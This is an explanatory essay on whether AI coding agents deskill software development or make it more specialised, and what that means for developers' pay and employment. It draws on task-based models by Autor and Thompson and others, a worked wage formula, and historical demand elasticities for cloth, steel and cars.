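# Does making software easier to build push workers out of knowledge work? How occupations lose or keep their skill under automation

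## What is being claimed about software work, and what would show it?

Software development means designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. It is a form of knowledge work, a term the management writer Peter Drucker brought into use in 1959 for jobs that depend mainly on trained judgement and information. Writers have never agreed on where knowledge work stops. Some include everyone who handles information, while others include only people who create something new with it. A developer who works out why a hospital's booking system loses appointments and fixes it is a knowledge worker under almost any definition. Knowledge work usually pays better than average, and software jobs have paid especially well.

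Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps from an instruction in ordinary language, now do much of the writing of code. A person who has never learned a programming language can describe a program to one and get back something that runs. This has led to a prediction about professional developers that has three steps. Easier tools will let more people build software. These new entrants will lower pay. Developers will then stop being well-paid knowledge workers, either because their job has become an ordinary one or because they leave it for work that uses less of their training.

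Each step in the argument can hold without the next. More people can become able to build software without developers' pay falling, if customers want enough extra software or if the newcomers build things for which nobody would have hired a developer, such as a teacher's quiz for one class. Pay can fall without developers leaving the occupation, and someone whose salary drops from very high to high is still a well-paid knowledge worker. Developers can also leave the occupation but stay in skilled work, for example by becoming product managers.

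### Tasks, occupations and expertise

Separating the work from the worker helps explain why entry might lower pay. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, an essay on how technology shifts work between people and machines, the economist David Autor (2013) defined a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. For a developer, fixing a broken login page is a task, and being able to read a stranger's code is a skill. An occupation is then the bundle of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do. A developer's bundle includes asking users what they need, choosing a database, writing code, checking a colleague's code, and fixing the site when it goes down at night.

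Some of those tasks are much harder to learn than others. Expertise is the trained ability to do a task that most people cannot do. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that it both raises pay and limits entry, since workers who lack it cannot take a job that requires it. They assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so the most demanding of these, the expert core, determine who can enter. For someone who builds payment systems, the expert core might include making sure that two simultaneous withdrawals cannot both empty the same account, but not changing the colour of a button. Automating the button change would therefore leave the barrier to entry in place, while an agent that prevented the withdrawal error reliably enough that nobody needed to check its work would remove much of the barrier.

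An occupation is deskilled when the job as it now stands takes less training or ability than it did before. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises the best-known theory of deskilling, Harry Braverman's, in which employers break complex work into narrow, repetitive steps so that they can use less-trained workers and pay less for labour. If a bank can give its payments code to someone with three months' training and an agent, and the code is sound, the job of payments developer has been deskilled. In specialisation, the opposite outcome, machines take over the easy tasks and the remaining job demands more expertise. The same bank might let agents produce every form and report, and keep only the people who can judge whether a design will survive a power cut in the middle of a transfer.

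Automation can raise pay for some workers in a profession and lower it for others. Autor and Thompson have a formal model of how pay and employment change depending on which tasks are automated, and they apply it to software in a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). Basic coding is a minor chore for senior engineers but the main skill junior engineers offer. They therefore expect senior engineers' pay to rise as agents take over routine code and leave them the architecture and the hard problems. For junior engineers, they predict lower entry-level wages, though employment may grow as people come in who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill. If they are right, the three-step claim holds in part for the lower half of the occupation and fails for the upper half, and an average over all "programmers" would hide the difference.

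The word "deskilling" can also mean a person's loss of skill, and this second use causes much confusion. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, applies the word to a skill that a learner once had but that atrophied from long disuse while AI did the task. An example is a developer who could once trace a memory leak by hand but no longer can after two years of delegating such work. The term also covers a skill that never forms because a machine did the practice. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) cites Braverman for "the erosion of human expertise", which merges the two meanings of deskilling.

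The skills a job requires and the skills its workers have can easily change separately. A job may stop requiring a skill that everyone in it still has, and pay may then fall. Or workers may lose a skill that the job still requires, which is bad for the quality of software but could raise the pay of the few experts who keep the skill, because they become scarcer.

### Does pay follow output or supply?

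*Will Programmer Compensation Decouple from Productivity* makes the argument for falling pay on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in the software industry. The post, written by a working programmer, reports shipping code two to three times as fast with a coding agent for about the same salary. It allows that wages may only be lagging and may catch up within 12 to 18 months, but it prefers the explanation that employers pay the wage that clears the hiring market at a programmer's skill level, rather than paying for output. On this account, programmers did well for decades because good software was hard to automate, hard to outsource, and closed to people without the skill. Agents weaken all three protections, so more people can write more code and the market-clearing wage comes under pressure.

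There are two mechanisms inside "more people can write more code", and the post does not separate them. More people is entry. More code per person is productivity, and it would enlarge the supply of programming even if the profession admitted nobody new. A reply beneath the post takes up the productivity half. In a competitive market the wage for an hour equals what the last hour of work is worth to the firm, which is the output of that hour times the value of each unit of output:

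wage = value per unit × units per hour

In the reply's worked example, a programmer completes one unit of work an hour, which the firm values at $100. With an agent, the programmer completes two units an hour, but the firm runs out of valuable projects sooner, and the last hour goes to work worth only $40 a unit. That hour is worth $80, so pay can fall by a fifth even though output has doubled and no new programmers have entered the field.

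The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of $40 a unit. At $50 the wage would not change, and at $60 the same doubling of output would raise it to $120. The example therefore shows that pay can fall even if no new workers enter, but leaves open whether it will. Another commenter, who had never built software and was learning to make apps with AI, first wondered whether something so easy could be a secure career. This commenter objects that cheaper software brings in organisations that could never afford it before and makes more features worth building. A third ties wages to how easily workers can be replaced, since almost anyone can now make a simple website, but people start to drop out as the work gets harder. On that view, newcomers push down pay only for work they are able to do, which is close to what Autor and Thompson expect.

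### Cheaper colleagues, new programmers, or a skill for everyone

The LessWrong post describes outsiders entering programming, while Anil Dash, a technologist and writer, describes programming work moving to people outside the field. His *What do coders do after AI?* (March 2026) divides coders into two groups, the larger of which took up programming as a stable, well-paid career. Dash expects this group to suffer badly, because agents are good at the standard business code its members mostly write, and because firms can let people in lower-paid product roles, who decide what a piece of software should do, delegate the coding to AI. He doubts that learning another programming language or earning another certificate would help.

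All three steps of the claim happen here at once, and they would be hard to see in the data because the entrants already work at the company and keep their titles. The coder may lose the job without ever taking a pay cut, while the cheaper labour is recorded under "product". Dash also warns that some employers use AI as a pretext for layoffs they wanted anyway, so a company's own account of why it cut developers is weak evidence.

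Dash thinks the smaller group, the people who program at weekends because they like it, may well keep their work, but that it will consist of describing software and testing the result. Dash expects real grief over the lost craft. Yet Dash also says in the same essay that AI takes away the drudgery of coding and leaves "the human, soulful parts", which describes specialisation. Dash seems to hold that the tool has opposite effects on the two groups. This is coherent, but the essay gives no way to tell how many coders are in each.

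Laurie Voss, a web developer who works in AI evaluation, has published a more hopeful forecast and then revised it in public. Voss (2025), in *AI's effects on programming jobs*, predicted many more programmers because there is a large unmet demand for software. For example, many dentists, insurers and government departments have bad websites because they cannot afford better ones at current prices. Voss expected newcomers to start by writing prompts and learn the underlying technical skills as they needed them. They would earn less on average than today's programmers, lowering the average wage, but today's programmers would mostly keep their jobs and salaries.

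By July 2026 Voss had revised the picture, writing in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* (2026) that the new builders had arrived but were marketers, teachers, founders and analysts who did not call themselves programmers. A marketing manager who builds her own dashboard with an agent still counts as a marketing manager. Voss called the earlier forecast "right about the developers, wrong about the title". In this account, programming was turning from a job into an ability found in many jobs, as typing had. In economics, *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016* also uses typing as an example, taking the Selectric, an electric typewriter, to illustrate how one tool might reduce typing by secretaries and increase it among economists.

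The typing comparison is less comforting than it first looks, because once everyone could type, typing earned no premium, and people whose only scarce skill was typing had nothing left to sell. Whether developers are in that position depends on what else their work includes. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Voss, September 2026) sorts the costs of making software by how soon agents will take over the work. Voss thinks the cost of writing code has already collapsed, and that review and maintenance will follow, then deploying and scaling software. Deciding what to build, judging what counts as good, and making the result pleasant to use may be safe. Voss adds that this remaining cost arises afresh with each piece of software and so, as software multiplies, "becomes the whole job", in a passage highlighted by Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog. Voss acknowledges assuming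 that there is no upper limit to the software people need, and concedes that readers who reject this assumption will probably think the profession doomed.

Some researchers doubt on other grounds that easier entry leads to lower pay. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026) grants that AI lets almost anyone produce software, but adds that it may widen the gap between producing a program and taking responsible charge of it. Oversight would then become the scarce skill, and pay for people who have it need not fall. Being able to build software also differs from being able to get hired to do it. The junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) felt that paid jobs had become harder to get, even as they watched non-developers move into technical work by chatting with an AI. A 2023 report with ties to GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, had projected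 the opposite, that beginners would gain most. The interviews record perceptions and cannot settle the matter, but they do show why a claim that entry is getting easier should specify whether it means entry to the activity or to the occupation.

### Signs that would tell the outcomes apart

These positions can be grouped into four possible outcomes, each of which should produce a different pattern of changes. The table shows the expected direction of each change for software developers relative to the rest of the workforce. The columns for deskilling, specialisation and falling demand build on Autor and Thompson's distinction between the amount of work in an occupation and the expertise it requires. The absorption column follows Voss's July 2026 account.

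| Sign | Deskilling with entry | Specialisation | Falling demand | Absorption into other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Rises | Falls, or lags behind the amount of software built | Falls | Flat or falling under the developer title, while people in other jobs build more software |
| Median pay | Falls | Rises | Falls or stalls | Unclear; depends on which developers keep the title |
| Spread of pay | Narrows if entrants can do the incumbents' work; widens if they fill a cheaper tier below | Low-paid posts thin out and experts pull ahead | No fixed pattern | Little extra pay for building software in other jobs |
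| Entrants' training | Shorter and more varied | Longer, with more experience required | Much as before, but fewer people get in | Training in another field, with software learned on the side |
| Where incumbents go | Stay at lower pay, or leave for better-paid skilled work | Experts stay; the less expert leave | Out of work, or into whatever is available | Into product or business roles, or firms whose product is software |

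Employment and pay are most useful when read together. Autor and Thompson point out that they move in the same direction when the amount of work changes, and in opposite directions when the required expertise changes. Falling employment could therefore reflect either specialisation or falling demand, and one needs the pay figures to tell which. The amount of work and the required expertise can also change at the same time, with effects that partly cancel, so flat figures need not mean that nothing has happened. Absorption is the hardest to detect because it happens outside the occupation. Evidence for it has to come from counts of software produced or from surveys of what marketers and analysts do at work.

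Job titles also add noise to the employment figures. US statistics count computer programmers, who write code to a given design, separately from software developers, who also work out what to build. When a firm promotes a programmer to developer, the first occupation shrinks and the second grows, even though no job has been lost or gained.

Median pay can also change when nobody's pay does. Suppose five developers earn $80,000, $100,000, $120,000, $140,000 and $160,000, for a median of $120,000. If four newcomers join at $60,000, the median drops to $80,000 although none of the original five took a pay cut, which is roughly what Voss forecast in 2025. If instead the two lowest-paid developers leave and are not replaced, the median rises to $140,000 although nobody got a raise. Only records that follow the same people from year to year can separate these cases from real changes in pay. The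 last step of the claim needs the same records, because a count of developers doesn't distinguish someone who leaves to become a product manager, and so stays in knowledge work, from someone who leaves to drive a delivery van.

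## Why can one tool lower pay in one occupation and raise it in another?

In 1980 about 1.62 million Americans worked as bookkeepers and accounting clerks, and 538,000 worked as stock and inventory clerks. Both jobs consisted largely of work that follows fixed rules. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and worked out prices. Computers took over much of this work. By 2018 the number of accounting clerks had fallen to 1.11 million, but their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, had risen from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks grew to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

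Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* opens with this pair because the usual economics of automation gives no reason to expect a difference. In most models, firms give each task to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply. When machines take over a task, the people who did it lose part of their share of the firm's revenue, and higher productivity may or may not make up for that loss. The outcome depends on how many tasks the machines take over. People often make the same assumption about measures of AI exposure, which count how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, and conclude that more exposure means worse prospects.

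Autor and Thompson argue that the effect on pay also depends on which tasks machines take over. In lecture slides from March 2026, they consider an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to machines. Output per worker rises whichever tasks these are. If they are the hard tasks, more people qualify for the remaining work, so employment rises and pay stays level or falls. If they are the easy tasks, pay rises and employment stays level or falls.

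### Ranked workers and bundled tasks

The model behind this places workers and tasks on one scale of expertise from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along it. A worker at 0.7 can do any task up to 0.7 and none above it. The model also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light goods, which anyone can do and machines never take over.

Every occupation bundles expert tasks with generic ones. Its number, φ (phi), is the rank of its hardest task, and its total amount of tasks is

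T = φ + θ(1 − φ)

where φ is the expert part and θ(1 − φ) is the generic part. The constant θ (theta) sets how much generic work there is, and more expert occupations have less of it. Each worker has to do everything in the bundle that machines don't do. Someone who can't manage one of those tasks produces nothing at all, and two people who can manage them all produce the same amount, however much more one of them knows. Autor and Thompson don't model why employers bundle tasks, but they give an everyday case. Professionals file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

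Automation is a level, I, which rises over time. Machines do every expert task up to I, so their share of an occupation's tasks is

machine share = min(φ, I) / T

Unlike models that only count tasks, this model assumes that once machines can do a task, nobody anywhere needs the skill it used to require. While I is below φ, only workers ranked φ or higher can enter the occupation. When I passes φ, only generic tasks are left for people, so anyone can enter.

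Suppose that θ = 2 and automation rises from 0.5 to just above 0.6. This affects an occupation of medium difficulty and a very demanding one as follows.

| | Occupation 0.6 | Occupation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total tasks, T | 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Machine share at I = 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.4 = 36% | 0.5 / 1.1 = 45% |
| Machine share just above I = 0.6 | 0.6 / 1.4 = 43% | 0.6 / 1.1 = 55% |
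| Workers who qualify at I = 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| Workers who qualify just above I = 0.6 | Everyone | 10% |
| Pay | Drops to the wage for generic work | Rises |
| Employment | Jumps | Stays level |

Both occupations lose the same tasks, the ones ranked between 0.5 and 0.6. Occupation 0.9 loses a slightly larger share of its bundle, yet its workers earn more because they get more done with more help from machines and nobody new can compete with them. In occupation 0.6, the lost tasks were the last ones that kept other people out, so new workers can compete and pay falls. These results hold if machines are productive enough and customers respond strongly enough to lower prices.

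Workers in occupation 0.6 gain nothing by changing jobs, because someone ranked exactly 0.6 can't do the hardest task in occupation 0.61, and all generic work pays the same. The third step of the claim about developers holds fully for them, since they lose skilled work whether they stay or leave. But this result depends partly on the model's assumption that they can't retrain. The newcomers earn somewhat more than before, because the wage for generic work rises as automation advances.

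The effect on pay also depends on timing. Pay in occupation 0.6 rises with each advance, for the same reason as pay in occupation 0.9, until machines take over its last expert task, and then it drops. Outside the model, machines need not start with the easiest task, so pay can also fall first and rise later. In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's inventory systems first took over the thinking in warehouse jobs. They argue that if robots now take over the lifting and carrying, the remaining jobs could become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

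### Four decades of American occupations

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson measured how the tasks of 303 US occupations changed between 1977 and 2018 and compared those changes with changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, so that the measure didn't rely on pay or schooling. Specialists save time by using words like "elasticity" with each other, so a job description that uses such words probably describes specialist work. Each word is scored by how rare it is in American school and college texts and by how much its use is confined to one subject. "Luminance" appears about once in ten million words, almost a thousand times less often than "color". An occupation's score is the average across its tasks.

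Occupations with higher expertise scores pay more. On average, those scoring one standard deviation higher paid roughly 16% more per hour in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson say these gaps remain after adjusting for education and type of occupation, but in the regressions in *Expertise*, the adjusted gaps are only about 7% and 12%.

Some of the scores are strange. In the slides by Autor and Thompson, singing a cappella scores 11.25, while monitoring the arrival, parking and refuelling of aircraft scores 4.15. They correct the worst cases with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. A more serious problem is that managers come out as inexpert because their official job descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Among managers, higher scores even go with lower pay. A developer's task of deciding what to build would probably come out as inexpert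 too. The measure is therefore least reliable for the work that many people expect to be left when agents write the code.

Comparing the two years was also difficult because the government had rewritten its task lists from scratch. Autor and Thompson used a language model to place each task description in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and counted two descriptions as the same task if they were close enough. They chose the cutoff by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. The distinctions can be fine. For file clerks, entering data with a keypunch counts as a removed task, and entering data into a computer counts as an added one.

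The main results, relative to other occupations, were as follows.

| Change in the occupation's tasks | Hourly pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | About 1.8% higher | About 5% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | About 3.3% higher | About 14% higher |

Both rows show the pattern the theory predicts, but the change in expertise on its own explains only about 3.5% of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2.3% of the differences in employment growth. The link with employment comes mostly from tasks that occupations lost. The estimated effect on employment of expertise added by new tasks is small and could easily be zero.

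A correlation over forty years can't show that automation was the cause, so Autor and Thompson turned to routine tasks, which computers can do by following explicit rules and which shrank from half of all tasks to under a third. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if every routine task had disappeared. The result can differ sharply between similar jobs. Their slides compare accounting clerks and payroll clerks, who were both near the 30th percentile of pay in 1980. Removing routine tasks raises the expertise score of accounting clerks by about two standard deviations and lowers that of payroll clerks by about two.

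This prediction worked well for pay, which rose in occupations expected to gain expertise and fell, relative to others, in those expected to lose it. For employment, the same test showed a clear negative effect only after Autor and Thompson left out four occupations where employment had collapsed: telephone, office machine, lathe and textile machine operators. They point out that in their model people always have some work left, whereas automation and foreign trade took almost all the work in these occupations. That is a fair reason to leave them out of the test, but it also means that developers can't rely on the model if they think AI might take over nearly all of their work.

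### What happened to the accounting clerks?

The accounting clerks fit the theory less well than they first seem to. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that automating an occupation's easiest task leads to "a narrowing of the pool of people that do it", but the formal model contains no such narrowing. The model assumes that every worker does all of an occupation's tasks, so every accounting clerk in 1980 could already do the hardest part of the job, and automating the easy parts would have disqualified nobody. It therefore predicts that employment would stay level and fall only relative to growing occupations, but half a million jobs disappeared.

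One of the assumptions must therefore be wrong for this case. Perhaps many firms in 1980 employed clerks who did only the simple bookkeeping, which would make real bundles looser than those in the model. Or perhaps, once software had made bookkeeping cheap, businesses didn't want enough extra bookkeeping to keep all the clerks busy. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that saturated demand is a plausible explanation. They rule it out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above one, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 1%.

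Saturated demand would not by itself raise pay by 39%, but it could raise the average if the clerks who left were mostly the lowest paid. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what the job pays the same people. Both seemed to play a part, but the estimates were too imprecise to separate them. Their results therefore describe changes in an occupation's pay, without showing how much of any fall comes from existing workers earning less and how much from lower-paid workers entering.

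The inventory clerks are the stronger case. Their numbers grew while their pay fell, which suggests that more people were competing for the work, since lower demand would have reduced their numbers and higher demand would have raised their pay. But some of these people may have come for reasons other than computers making the work easier. Autor and Thompson cite a finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that workers displaced from routine jobs mainly push down the pay of less-educated workers. Some people who lost factory or office jobs may well have ended up in stockrooms, regardless of whether the work there had come to require less expertise.

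### Looser bundles and more than one kind of skill

The trouble with the accounting clerks comes partly from a mismatch between the theory and the test. In the model only the hardest task determines who can enter an occupation, while the regressions use the average across all tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, use a formula that covers both. If r is the expertise that a task requires, the entry requirement for the occupation is

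R = (weighted average of r^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with more weight on more important tasks. When ρ (rho) is 1, R is the ordinary average. As ρ grows, the hardest task counts for more and more, until it alone decides.

If a job has three equally important tasks with requirements of 1, 1 and 4, the average requirement is 2 and the hardest task requires 4. Automating one of the easy tasks raises the average to 2.5 but leaves the hardest task at 4. Automating the hard task lowers both figures to 1. The disagreement is therefore over whether losing easy tasks makes a job harder to enter. Hosseini and Lichtinger think the hardest-task rule is too strict, because people can make up for weakness in one task with strength in another. A developer who writes clumsy database queries but is very good at finding out what users need can often get hired.

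They also add a change that *Expertise* leaves out. AI can make a task easier without taking it over, as when a paralegal drafts part of a document that used to need an attorney. Much AI-assisted programming is of this kind, since a person still directs the work and answers for it. Hosseini and Lichtinger then set the resulting entry against the gain in productivity. Rearranged slightly, their approximation for the change in an occupation's pay is

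change in pay ≈ [(σ − 1) × productivity gain − entry] / (σ + ε)

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of demand, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the number of workers responds to pay. Entry is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job at current pay, divided by the number already in it. With σ = 2 and ε = 1, a productivity gain of 30% and entry of 15% would raise pay by about 5%. The same gain with entry of 60% would lower pay by about 10%.

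Easier entry lowers developers' pay if the number of developers grows enough relative to their productivity. How much is enough depends on demand, and how many people enter depends on how many were just short of qualifying. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that very few workers are close to meeting the entry requirements of the most expert occupations, so even a large cut in those requirements lets in few people, and pay at the top rises strongly. Occupations in the upper middle of the pay scale also gain a lot of productivity, but they attract far more entrants.

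The single ranking of workers is harder to defend, since a senior software engineer couldn't step into a nurse's job even if engineering ranks higher. In a second version of their model, Hosseini and Lichtinger replace the ranking with estimates of how long it takes to retrain from any occupation to any other, so a nurse is much closer to medicine than to law. In this version, easier entry still narrows pay differences between occupations by about 9% in the long run, and four fifths of that narrowing happens within nine years.

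In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) give each worker five separate skills, which they estimate from a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979. In their simulations, too, the occupations that gain the most workers are often the ones whose relative pay falls most, so the mechanism doesn't depend on a single ranking.

The overall effect on wages is much less certain. In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario, AI raises average wages by 28% and reduces the wage ratio between high and low earners by 24%, mainly because it makes tasks easier for less skilled people. When they add the costs of adopting AI, which are highest for those same people, average wages rise by only 0.3%. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's main calibration, inequality between occupations rises on balance because productivity gains go mostly to occupations that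 already pay well. Both teams used language models to rate how AI could affect each task, so their figures are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of what wages will be.

Data from the first years of generative AI support part of the theory. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey compared hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*). Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Wages rose where AI took over the routine parts of a job and left more specialised work. Where automation lowered the expertise required, advertised pay didn't rise, according to the summary by Hosseini and Lichtinger. This fits the theory, but a clear fall in pay would be stronger evidence.

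### Passing hard problems to someone else

Knowledge hierarchies, an older family of models, drop the assumption that each worker must be able to do the whole job. The economist Luis Garicano introduced them in 2000 and later developed them with Esteban Rossi-Hansberg. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to more knowledgeable "solvers", so a novice can hold a job without being able to solve its hardest problems. In many software teams, for example, a junior developer fixes the bugs she understands and asks a senior colleague about the rest.

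Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs have used knowledge hierarchies to study AI. In these models, as Autor and Thompson describe them, one technology can raise the value of people who know more and lower the pay of people who know less, as it can in *Expertise*. But in a knowledge hierarchy, the effect on pay moves in one direction as knowledge increases. In *Expertise*, a small advance in automation hurts people in the narrow band of occupations that have just lost their last expert task, and it helps everyone above and below them.

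The effect on pay also depends on how people use the AI. Althoff and Reichardt point to what Ide and Talamàs call non-autonomous AI, which doesn't work alone but helps less skilled people solve hard problems, and so raises their relative pay. For example, a coding assistant can explain a difficult bug to a junior developer who would otherwise need a senior colleague's help. If an agent instead fixes the ordinary bugs by itself and passes the difficult ones to a person, it replaces the junior developer's work and leaves the senior developer with more to do. The same product can be used in both ways, so we can't tell whose pay is at risk just from knowing that a firm has bought it.

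### Is writing code the expert core?

In their essay, Autor and Thompson suggest asking whether AI will automate the expert or the inexpert tasks in a job, rather than whether it will automate the job. The same task can be the expert part of one occupation and a chore in another, as proofreading is for an editorial assistant and a professor. They apply this idea to writing code, and forecast higher pay for senior software engineers and lower pay but possibly more jobs for juniors.

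This forecast goes somewhat beyond their evidence. The formal model treats everyone qualified for an occupation as equally productive, so it fits the forecast only if senior and junior engineers count as separate occupations. The data on differences within occupations are limited. In their slides, Autor and Thompson use a 2008 survey in which 1,295 workers described their own duties. Workers who described more expert duties earned more, but adjusting for occupation, education, experience and demographics removed three quarters of the link, and the remainder was barely distinguishable from zero.

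Early evidence also goes against the forecast about entry-level jobs. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, find that US vacancies for junior developers fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones after the release of ChatGPT. More people could still be building software, since some may do it under other job titles. But firms don't seem to be using the tools to hire large numbers of less trained developers, though the model implies they would when machines take over an occupation's core expert tasks.

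Diagnosis is expert work for doctors. Autor and Thompson expect that if AI lets nurse practitioners do more of it, doctors' pay may fall while nurse practitioners' pay rises, though they add that medical guilds will surely try to prevent this. Most software developers need no licence, so employers are free to hire a less trained person with an AI agent if that person can do the job.

Who can build software with an agent depends on what people still have to know once the agent has written the code. Someone making a booking page for a hairdresser can try it out and ask the agent to fix what looks wrong. That job no longer requires reading code, so anyone who understands hairdressers can do it. With a system that moves money between banks, somebody has to be confident that it won't lose a payment in a situation nobody thought to test. For now, that may take a person who could have written the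 code, in which case the skill stays in the expert core even if developers never type a line of code.

Deciding what to build may require a great deal of expertise, but not necessarily a programmer's. A nurse who has run a ward for ten years may know better than any developer what a rota system should do. If agents can handle the rest, building that system might take as much expertise as before, but developers would still lose their advantage because the expertise needed would be the nurse's. A single ranking of expertise would miss this, since it would show that the job's requirements hadn't changed but not that the incumbents no longer met them.

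Checking may also be automated. Autor and Thompson note that teams of a human and a computer once beat both humans and computers at chess, but soon computers played better alone. They are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050. Higher pay for senior developers wouldn't show that their expert work is safe from automation, because in the model pay rises both in occupations whose expert core is safe and in those whose expert core is about to be automated.

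## Can growing demand for software keep pay up while more people enter?

Whether developers' pay holds up as entry gets easier depends largely on how much more software customers buy once agents make it cheaper. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas and Shukla, 2026) gives an example in which ten workers each make one calculator a day, until a new tool lets each make ten. Nine workers lose their jobs if customers still want about ten calculators a day, but the firm hires if they want more than a hundred at the lower price.

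### The race between demand and entry

Let L be the number of developers, A the amount of software each one produces in a year, w their pay, and P the price of a unit of software. Four assumptions are enough to work out what happens to pay:

output = A × L

P = w / A

quantity bought = D × P^(−ε)

L = S × w^σ

The second line assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition passes every saving on to customers. In the third, D is how much software customers want at a given price, and ε is the elasticity of demand. In the fourth, S is how many people are able and willing to do the job at a given wage, so it rises when the skill barrier falls. The elasticity of supply, σ, is the percentage by which the number of developers grows when pay rises by 1%. (Hosseini and Lichtinger's similar formula uses σ and ε the other way round.)

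Output has to equal the quantity bought. Replacing P with w/A gives the number of developers that customers will pay for:

L = D × A^(ε−1) × w^(−ε)

This must equal the number who want the job, S × w^σ. Solving for w and taking logarithms gives

Δln w = [(ε − 1) × Δln A + Δln D − Δln S] / (ε + σ)

where Δln is the change in the natural logarithm, which for small changes is close to the percentage change. Growth in D raises pay and growth in S lowers it. Higher productivity raises pay if ε is above 1 and lowers it if ε is below 1.

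Suppose productivity doubles (Δln A = 0.693), S rises by 50% (Δln S = 0.405), σ is 1 and D stays the same. These figures are invented to show how the formula works.

| Elasticity of demand, ε | Pay | Employment | Price of software | Software bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −39% | −9% | −70% | +82% |
| 1.5 | −2% | +47% | −51% | +193% |
| 2.5 | +20% | +80% | −40% | +260% |

In the middle row, sales nearly triple and employment grows by almost half, yet pay falls slightly. Pay holds steady or rises only if ε is at least 1 + 0.405/0.693, or about 1.6. That threshold depends on how many people enter relative to the gain in productivity. If the tool raised output per developer by only 30% but still made 50% more people able to do the job, ε would have to be about 2.5.

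The same formula fits the LessWrong reply in which a programmer's output doubles and pay falls by a fifth, with the number of programmers held fixed. In that example, the value of a unit falls from $100 to $40, which implies a demand elasticity of about 0.76. Pay would have risen if the value had fallen only to $60, which implies an elasticity of about 1.36.

The elasticity of supply, σ, doesn't affect the threshold, but it affects who bears the loss when demand falls short. *Recruitment of Foreigners* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2015) estimates a long-run σ of about 5.4 for American computer scientists during the internet boom. Supply is this elastic because students change subjects and workers change occupations when relative pay moves. With σ at 5.4 instead of 1, the first row of the table would show pay down by 12% and employment down by 25%. Developers with good alternatives would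 mostly leave rather than accept much lower pay. Whether they stayed in skilled work would depend on those alternatives.

All this assumes that developers are interchangeable, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. One can instead apply the formula separately to each kind of work. If newcomers can build booking pages but not payment systems, S rises only for booking pages. With ε at 1.5 and productivity doubled in both kinds of work, pay would fall by 2% for people who build booking pages and rise by 15% for those who build payment systems.

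### How cloth, steel and cars ran out of new buyers

The elasticity of demand can change a great deal over the life of an industry. James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) found a similar sequence in long-run data on American cotton cloth, steel and cars. Machines kept reducing the labour needed per unit of output, but employment grew for decades before it fell. Output per hour in cotton rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more people. Makers of woven cloth still employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but by 2011 they employed 16,000.

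Bessen estimated demand per person, so that population growth wouldn't count as a response to lower prices. These are the elasticities at each end of the data:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

This happens because people value some of a product's many uses far more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a lot, and cloth curtains are worth less. While cloth is expensive, a price cut makes many new uses affordable. Once it is cheap, people already have nearly all the cloth they want.

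The same thing could happen with software. Imagine a town with 100 possible uses for custom software, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. At a price of $80,000, 20 of them are worth paying for. If developers' productivity doubles while their pay stays the same, the price halves to $40,000 and 60 are worth paying for. Sales triple, so the town needs 50% more developers. If productivity doubles again, the price falls to $20,000 and the number rises to 80. Sales grow by only a third, so the town needs a third fewer developers.

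Bessen's curves fit the data closely, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough". Foreign trade also explains part of the decline. Bessen estimates that technology and weak demand growth account for 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, but only about a third of those lost after 1995. The figures measure employment in these industries, not pay, and Bessen takes the wage as given, so the analysis leaves out how new workers entering a field affect pay.

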